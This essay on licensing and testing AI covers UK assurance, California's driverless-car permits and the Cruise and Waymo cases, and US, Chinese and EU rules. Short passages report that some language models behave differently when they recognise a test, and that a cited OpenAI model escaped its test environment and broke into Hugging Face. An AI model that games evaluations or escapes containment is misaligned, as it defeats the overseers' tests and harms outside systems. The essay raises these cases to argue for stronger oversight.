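In September 2025 the British government published a plan to improve the quality of AI assurance, which covers auditing and other ways of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. It counted 524 companies in this market, employing about 12,500 people, and admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Customers could not easily judge the existing certificates for individuals, and no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued any of them until PECB was accredited in August 2026.

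The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| | What somebody would check | Government's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills | Most promising, but prepare first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Too early |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence | Too early |

"Registration" has a stricter meaning here than in California. An authority would assess each person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards before adding them to the list.

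The government postponed certifying methods mainly because experts do not yet agree on the best ones, and it feared that certificates would suggest that they did. There were also practical obstacles. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms stay out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also adapt their methods to each client, and a certified method would be hard to update. The government put off accrediting firms because their services varied so much and there were too few standards to accredit them against.

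The lack of agreement also makes it harder to examine people. An examiner needs to know the right answer, and if experts disagree about how to audit a model, a candidate could fail for preferring a method that later turns out to be better. The government partly accepted this and postponed any examination until a group of experts had listed the necessary skills and written a voluntary code of ethics. It suggested starting with auditors because auditing was relatively mature.

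Certifying individuals has a clear advantage over certifying methods or firms because the certificate can follow an auditor from one employer to the next. But an AI audit takes technical, legal and auditing skills that few people combine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, made seven recommendations for building the profession. Hersey (2025) reports in *Professionalize AI assurance to drive uptake ahead of UK regulation, report urges* that these included modular certification. Separate certificates for each skill would let a firm assemble a team with the right mix, and a client could see which skills were missing.

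Progress has been slow. The government launched its group of experts in June 2026, nine months after the plan, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance* lists the work due in that year, including a skills framework, a code of ethics and a registration process, and describes a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. The group has yet to choose between certification and registration. In September 2026 the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). That month BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still telling the industry that it needed to professionalise (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026).

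Several members of the group could profit from its advice. BCS sells professional qualifications, BSI certifies companies and UKAS charges for accreditation. They are also among the few British organisations that know how to run such schemes, so leaving them out would have been foolish. But while Friedman expected people already in a trade to push for stricter entry rules, here the organisations that run the examinations could push for them too.

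The plan does less to make auditors independent. It lists the market's four barriers as quality, skills, access to information and innovation, and does not include the fact that companies pay their own auditors. The code of ethics will cover independence, which may help an auditor who wants to resist a client, but it will not stop clients from choosing their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

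### Licensing the engineers

These schemes would examine the people who check AI systems. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the American law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed starting with the engineers who build them, who would need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline its own members.

Sharma argues that many harms begin with engineering decisions, and that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. An examination could help engineers who lack the knowledge. The licence itself might help those under pressure from employers, because an engineer who refused to release a dangerous product could point out that any licensed replacement would have the same duty.

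A licence would also give engineers more to lose. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in future earnings along with the licence. Accepting a $50,000 bonus to ignore a failed safety test would lose the engineer money on average if the chance of being caught were 5%, but would be profitable if it were 1%. As with auditors, the licence would do little to help engineers resist their employers unless the profession was willing to punish its own members.

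One objection is that a doctor treats a patient, whereas hundreds of people may work on an AI model, and some of them may never meet. Lawmakers could require one licensed engineer to approve each release, as American states often do for building plans. However, that engineer would have to rely on a great deal of work that no one person could check, and might become a scapegoat.

Another objection is that the field may not have enough settled knowledge to test. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. AI engineering has even less settled practice to examine. A profession that wrote its own entry rules might also set them too high, as Leland predicted, or base them on the methods its leading members already used. If those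 members worked for the largest developers, a test could keep out engineers from smaller rivals without making anyone safer.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the examinations for American state engineering licences, introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it after April 2019. When it announced the decision, 81 people had taken the examination in five sittings.

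This does not show that the examination was bad. Most American software engineers could work without a licence, partly because many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. Passing took months of preparation and gave most of them nothing they needed. Sharma's licence would attract far more candidates because it would be compulsory, but a voluntary certificate for AI engineers could easily fail for lack of candidates too unless employers or customers asked for it.

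### Does testing improve the work?

Research on other occupations has produced mixed results. The clearest benefit came from licensing midwives in the United States. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced the number of women who died in or soon after childbirth by about 7%.

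That figure covers all births, including those attended by doctors. If midwives attended 40% of births and their patients had died at the same rate as doctors' patients, a 7% fall overall would mean a fall of about 17% among the midwives' patients. Some of the improvement may have come from women switching from midwives to doctors rather than from better midwives. The laws also differed in what they required, and the 7% is the effect of licensing in general, not of examinations alone.

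A study of American teachers isolates the effect of testing better. Most states require new public school teachers to pass a standardised test. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008), Angrist and Guryan found that these requirements raised teachers' pay but found no evidence that they attracted teachers with stronger educational backgrounds. A test can keep out the weakest candidates and still fail to raise the average, because its cost and inconvenience put off good candidates who have other options. The study did not measure how well the teachers taught, so they may have learned something useful while preparing.

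As in early midwifery, anyone can enter AI auditing, and some practitioners probably know very little. But by 1900 much was known about safe childbirth, such as the importance of clean hands, and an examiner could ask about it. Experts on AI agree on much less. The authorities also counted deaths in childbirth, while nobody counts the faults that AI auditors miss, so it would be harder to tell whether a test for auditors had worked.

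Potential AI auditors, like some teachers, have other career options. Someone who understands how advanced models fail can usually earn a good living building them. A long and expensive route into auditing could deter many of these people while keeping applicants who are good at passing examinations.

Accountants, whom California already treats differently, provide some evidence of this. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, studied a rule that American states adopted at different times, which raised the education required for a licence to 150 hours of college credit, about one year more than an ordinary degree. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, deterring strong candidates as well as weak ones. Judged by their later careers, accountants who qualified under the rule were no better than the others. Both groups had passed the same professional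 examination, so the study is evidence against requiring the extra year of education but not against the examination.

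## Permits for driverless cars

A driverless taxi company deploys an AI system that does the same job as the motorists of 1903, so its permits are easy to compare with their licences. California has allowed companies to test such cars under permit since 2014 and has taken some permits away. It requires far more than a fee before a company may carry the public without a driver, but it does not give the software a driving test.

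### Three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, a year after publishing the proposed text, which it revised twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company starts by testing its cars with a safety driver, an employee or contractor who sits at the wheel ready to take over. It can then apply to test them with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally to offer them to the public, which the rules call deployment. The details below come from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

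| | Testing with a safety driver | Testing without one | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,275 |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No expiry date |
| Earlier testing on public roads | None | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 50,000 miles without one |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, with a second permit |

Self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, which California used to ban, need 500,000 miles at each stage. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

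The fees are far too small to deter a company that can afford to build a driverless car. The insurance rule is more demanding because a company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. As with ordinary motor insurance, an insurer has a reason to assess how well the car drives. But the company may post a bond or insure itself instead of buying a policy, and if it insures itself, no outsider has to assess the driving.

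A safety driver must have held a driving licence for three years and have an almost clean record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The person supervising the software has therefore normally passed a driving test, though the software has not.

### What the company certifies and the state reviews

To get a deployment permit, a company must certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law and cannot operate outside the roads and conditions the company has specified. It must also certify that the cars record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, that they meet industry standards against cyberattack, and that the company is satisfied from its own tests that the cars are safe. The people who sign the supporting plans and reports do so under penalty of perjury.

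The company also describes its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It submits data on its test miles, collisions, sudden braking and cars that got stuck in traffic. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, and it approves the application only if it concludes from this material that the risk is reasonable. Unlike a council in 1904, the DMV can refuse an applicant whose cars seem dangerous.

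Nearly all the evidence comes from the applicant. The rules do not require a state examiner to ride in the car, choose a route or set it a task. They also set no maximum number of collisions during the 50,000 test miles, so the DMV has to judge whether a record is good enough. A fault that causes trouble every 10,000 miles would almost certainly appear in that distance, but there is a 95% chance that one that does so every million miles would not appear.

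By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a safety driver, six had at some time received a permit to test without one, and three had reached the last stage, a driverless deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The later permits may be screening out weak systems, but some companies may have run out of money or never applied.

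A taxi service also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot permits, under which rides must be free, and deployment permits, under which companies can charge. Applicants for either kind of driverless permit must submit a plan for protecting passengers, and applicants for a deployment permit must already have a DMV deployment permit. CPUC's *Drivered AV Application Packet* (2018) listed a filing fee of $1,000 or $1,500 for a pilot permit, depending on its class. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave CPUC's permit system unchanged. The passenger plan is another document written by the company, though it covers matters the DMV may neglect, such as what a rider should do if the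 car stops somewhere dangerous.

### The Cruise collision

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It considered both too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

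On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran her over before stopping. The car then tried to pull over while she was still underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after one. The woman survived with serious injuries.

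Cruise showed DMV officials a video of the crash the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

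Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. But it found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting, and even on the account most favourable to Cruise, its staff did not mention the dragging there.

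Cruise stopped driverless rides throughout the United States two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving that regulator a false report. These penalties totalled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on the business. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

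### What the suspension could and could not do

The DMV removed every driverless Cruise car from California's roads 11 days after it received the full video. In 1903 a court that suspended a licence stopped one motorist, but the DMV's decision stopped a whole fleet because the same software drove every car. The shared software had also made the fault more dangerous, because for 22 days after the collision any car in the fleet might have reacted in the same way to a person trapped underneath it.

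The threat of suspension can also make a company's statements more reliable. A company that could lose its whole business for lying about safety has a strong reason to tell the truth, even if no official checks each statement. But the threat works only if the company expects the authorities to discover a lie. Cruise's crash happened on a busy city street, emergency crews had to free the victim, and another agency knew what had happened. An applicant runs a much smaller risk of being caught if it leaves an embarrassing result from a private test track out of its safety case.

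Revocation also came too late to help the woman under the car. The DMV knew the fleet was causing trouble and had asked in August for it to be cut, but the earlier incidents had not revealed this fault. To find it, Cruise would have had to test what its software did after hitting a pedestrian, and nobody outside the company was responsible for checking that it had done so.

The DMV has since tried to rely less on chance to discover problems. It used to learn about cars stuck in traffic from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Cruise's former rival, stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, and the company kept one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now report such stoppages every month and answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

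Police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice with the car's documents, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so it may not know if a company fails to report a notice. The Act of 1903 was better designed in this respect, because the court had to report a conviction to the council. The notice carries no set penalty. A separate law will allow fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

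### Waymo and the freeways

The new rules let the DMV restrict a permit without withdrawing it, for example by cutting the fleet, limiting the hours or requiring a safety driver. The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

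The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits to finish investigating. Nobody had yet been hurt on Highway 101, as Waymo pointed out to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV acted within a week, and Waymo's taxis kept serving ordinary streets. That is a large improvement on 2023, when the department had to choose between a voluntary arrangement and a complete ban.

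Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May over the same problem, and that in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. To lift the ban, Waymo must now satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is close to a competence test on a single skill, except that Waymo supplies its own results.

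A ban also does harm if the cars are safer than the people who would otherwise be driving. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. If the same were true on freeways, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis would be in more danger. But the figure is the company's own, and cars with a good average record can still be dangerous in rare situations. The DMV had to decide about closed lanes with workers in them, and the average is weak evidence of how the cars behave there.

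### Britain's two credentials

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, sets separate requirements for the car and the business that runs it. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A company, usually the carmaker or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives and show that it has a good reputation and enough money. If the vehicle is to travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

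One company could both develop the software and operate the cars, as Waymo does in California. Separate licences matter when a developer sells its system to a taxi firm. The software may be excellent while the firm neglects the cars' sensors or leaves nobody to answer the telephone. An operator's licence lets the government stop that firm from operating without banning every car that uses the software.

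The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It resembles the standard British courts use to judge careless driving. But the wording leaves open whether a vehicle must meet the standard in every situation or only overall. A fleet with very few crashes might pass on its total record even if it sometimes drove into roadworks that a careful human would have avoided.

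Under the Act, the responsible company or a licensed operator commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it ought to provide. The DMV's main complaint against Cruise was that it had withheld information. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, so it cannot rely entirely on what a company told it at the start. The Act does not prescribe a driving test and leaves the method of assessing vehicles largely to regulations.

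In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main system of authorisation and operator licensing was still about a year away in late 2026, so nobody could yet know how strictly officials would apply it.

### Should the software take a driving test?

A state driving test would give the authorities some evidence that did not come from the applicant. It might also be better value for software than for people, because one test can cover thousands of identical cars. An examiner can repeat it a hundred times without fatigue affecting the results, and can simulate emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. Simulation weakens Balfour's objection to the cost of a thorough test, although simulated roadworks may lack the details that cause the car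 to make mistakes.

Nevada tried a road test in 2012, when officials rode through Las Vegas in a Toyota Prius that Google had equipped to drive itself. Google chose the route, and its staff had to take control twice, but the car passed. This is a better argument for letting the examiner choose the route than for having no test.

A short test cannot show that a car rarely crashes. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and an examiner could watch only a tiny fraction of that. Some faults are also too obscure for a test to find. In October 2021 a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign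 after a tiny rounding error made its driving system shut down. The DMV suspended the permit, and the company corrected the code.

Engineers can also tune a system to pass a fixed test. A learner who practises reversing round a corner gets better at steering in general, but a programmer can fix one manoeuvre without improving any other. Suppose a system mishandles 10% of all traffic situations, and the state tests it on 50 of them. If the 50 are a secret random sample, the system has about a 0.5% chance of handling them all. If the state publishes the list, the company can correct those 50 and be certain of passing, while the system still mishandles almost 10% of everything else. A system that mishandles only 0.1% of situations would pass the secret test 95% of the time. Only the secret test would help the state tell the two systems apart, because both could pass the published one.

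Software could also behave differently when it recognises a test, as some language models do. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during the test.

For a few essential skills, however, tuning cars to the test does no harm. If every company perfects its cars' response to a stopped school bus or a closed lane because the state has announced a test of it, the public gets what it wanted. An examination could therefore have a published part that covers these basics and a secret part that changes each time. It would keep out obviously bad systems, but the state would still need incident reports and the power to restrict permits to deal with rare faults.

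The state would also need to decide when to repeat the test. A human driver remains the same person after passing, but a company can replace its cars' driving software overnight. California requires a new application before a deployed car can use a new type of road, cover a new area or go more than 15 miles an hour faster, but its list of such changes does not include a new version of the software. Retesting every minor update could delay urgent repairs, so the state might test major versions before release and a sample of the others afterwards. It would also have to keep inventing new test situations, because a driverless car's cameras record the whole test.

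## Licences for AI developers: fees, government approval and tests of models

A driverless car only has to drive, and most people agree on what counts as driving badly. Developers sell the same general-purpose AI model to programmers, schoolchildren and chemists, so a regulator who wants to test it must first decide which of its abilities matter. New York largely avoids this problem because it asks big developers to identify themselves. Bills in Congress would have somebody examine a developer's safety work or the model itself, and China already tests a model's answers before the public can use the model.

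### Filing and payment in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It defines a frontier model by the same threshold as the Illinois law, 10²⁶ operations used in training. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment identifies these developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year, instead of by computing power.

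Before such a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its ownership if it is privately or closely held. The company must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the company renews the statement every two years, and the payments fund the office that administers the Act.

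A large developer therefore may not operate in New York without filing, but nobody judges whether it can build a safe model. An official could check the address and the list of owners, but neither describes the model. Cybersecurity Law Report describes New York's filing as a condition of operating and the payment as an additional duty, whereas Illinois makes both a condition. The difference hardly matters to companies of this size. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or at most 0.4% of its revenue.

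The Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Department within 72 hours. But each large developer writes its own framework, and legislators dropped the outside audit required in an earlier version. The Department can make further rules, including the "additional reporting or publication requirements" suggested in the Act. It could use these to learn much more about how developers test their models, but a reporting requirement would not let it refuse a release.

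If a dangerous model appears, the filing will tell the state who owns the company and whom to contact. The main risk is that people will mistake the filing for approval, particularly because the Department also licenses banks, which have to meet much stricter requirements.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Three years earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked for a far stricter licence. He told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts.

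An IBM executive at the same hearing preferred regulation of particular uses of AI. This approach works well for software that ranks job applicants, because the employer using it is easy to find, but badly for a model that could help somebody make a weapon, because that person will not apply for permission.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023, gave the fullest early argument for regulating developers. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after a model is in use, that it is hard to stop people misusing a model once they have access to it, and that the abilities can spread quickly through theft or open publication. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing. A regulator could stop a release by refusing a licence to deploy the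 model, while a licence to develop would apply earlier, before anyone could steal the model or use it inside the company.

That September the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework. An independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A licensed developer would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting incidents. The framework set no pass mark, so developers could not tell from it whether they would have to pass a real test or only file paperwork.

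Congress did not adopt it. The federal government later opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Blocking models without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, Defense One (2026) reported. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order relies on voluntary cooperation and gives the government access to certain models 30 days before release, where an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The order cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

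The government found another way to block models. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office called the manoeuvre awkward. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford could describe a bill requiring approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

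Informal government approval of this kind can be quick, but developers have no published standard to prepare for, and the public cannot tell what the government required before approving a model. Those are good reasons to write the approval power into law, even if the government has used it sensibly so far.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill developed part of their draft Great American AI Act, which would have licensed the auditors of large developers. It divides developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

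| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | File a statement and pay a fee; publish a risk framework; commission a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside organisation assess its risk management at least every six months |

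The middle tier combines the New York filing with an audit duty worded much like Illinois's. A large developer may not operate a frontier model unless it has a current statement and has paid the fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI could easily afford. The bill also lets the federal Attorney General ask for a court order, which would be more effective.

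Under the Illinois law, an honest auditor can report that a developer has followed a poor framework. The top tier would address this weakness by having the outside organisation judge whether the framework and the developer's risk management in practice are adequate. The organisation would also cover models the developer uses only internally. It would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, but the developer would still choose the organisation.

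Under this bill, assessors face a harder examination than developers. A Commerce Department official could license an assessor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

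The standard for adequacy is less clear. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the 1,000 expected deaths amount to a risk of $10 billion, and the model passes easily. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the risk is $200 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent assessors could reach opposite answers.

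The July bill allowed the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It did not require approval before every release. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the bills before Congress, say it sets no binding federal safety standards, and note that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

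### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is a full licensing bill, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would examine the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve them. The regulator would therefore depend on the quality of those organisations' tests. If a developer could choose its own verifier, it would have the same reason as the factories in Gujarat to look for a lenient one.

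The SAFE AI Act goes further and would put government evaluators inside the companies. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

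Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before its developer applies for a licence to release it. Lieu's office cites an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set conditions on how companies do research. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A test at release cannot restrict research in this way, because the research is finished by then. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

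| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, in tiers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| What somebody examines | Developer's management of catastrophic risk | Model, before release | Model, before internal use and before release |
| Who examines | Licensed outside organisations | Outside verification organisations | Government evaluators |
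| Approval needed for every release | No | Yes | Model must meet government standards |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Regulator considers it dangerous | Fails the standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. The Secretary's emergency powers are an exception and would begin almost at once.

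None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, so a company with federal approval would still have to file its statement in New York. In September, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### China's examination of answers

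Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

The national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, came into force on 1 November 2025 and closely follows a technical document of February 2024. It sets pass marks and minimum sizes for test-question banks and samples, which makes it much more specific than any of the American proposals.

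| What the assessor checks | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

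The last row prevents a developer from passing the refusal test with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise train its model to avoid.

A model that gives unacceptable answers to 15% of the questions in the bank has almost no chance of scoring 90% on a random sample of 1,000. But a model can pass while failing every question on one serious risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks it treats as most serious, and 50 is only 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed all 50 questions on one of these risks and passed everything else would score about 97.5%, and one that failed completely on three would still be likely to pass. The refusal test has the same gap, because 20 questions on one risk are only 4% of a bank of 500.

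The company can run the assessment itself or hire somebody else to, and it uses its own bank of questions. A developer can therefore tune its model to the questions, as it could tune driving software to a published test. Officials also ask questions that are harder to predict. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the regulator's local offices were putting batches of their own questions to models, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation and needed months of guessing and adjusting to pass.

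The test mostly measures compliance with rules on content. Eight of the 31 risks concern material such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and 12 concern commercial wrongs or other people's rights, such as privacy. Only two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern the quality of the answers. No category covers a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping its developer's control.

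China therefore has a competence test that a developer can fail, but passing it is weak evidence about the dangers that the American bills address. The examination shows that a government can test hundreds of AI services before the public uses them, and that a government with that power may readily use it to control political speech.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms than the Chinese standard but relies more on developers to examine themselves. A provider, usually the developer, must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling or using it. High-risk systems include software for ranking job applicants, marking examinations and deciding who can borrow money.

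For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment alone, and no outsider has to run the software. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documents and design process against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. It must also enter the system in a European database. But providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside body to do the assessment unless they have applied recognised technical standards. AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices, goes through those checks.

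According to the Act's preamble, the professionals who certify products have limited experience of AI, so outside assessment should be limited at first. Lord Balfour said much the same about the police in 1903. The European answer is better than his, because the Act at least specifies what a system must achieve, including in accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A provider also takes a risk by signing a false declaration, because national authorities can demand its documents, order it to withdraw the product and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

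The closest British comparison to the CE mark on recruitment software is the declaration of physical fitness that drivers made from 1930. The declaration deterred some dishonest applicants, but a person who sincerely overestimated his eyesight would still sign it. Similarly, an employer buying the software cannot tell from the CE mark whether the provider tested it carefully or merely believed that it worked.

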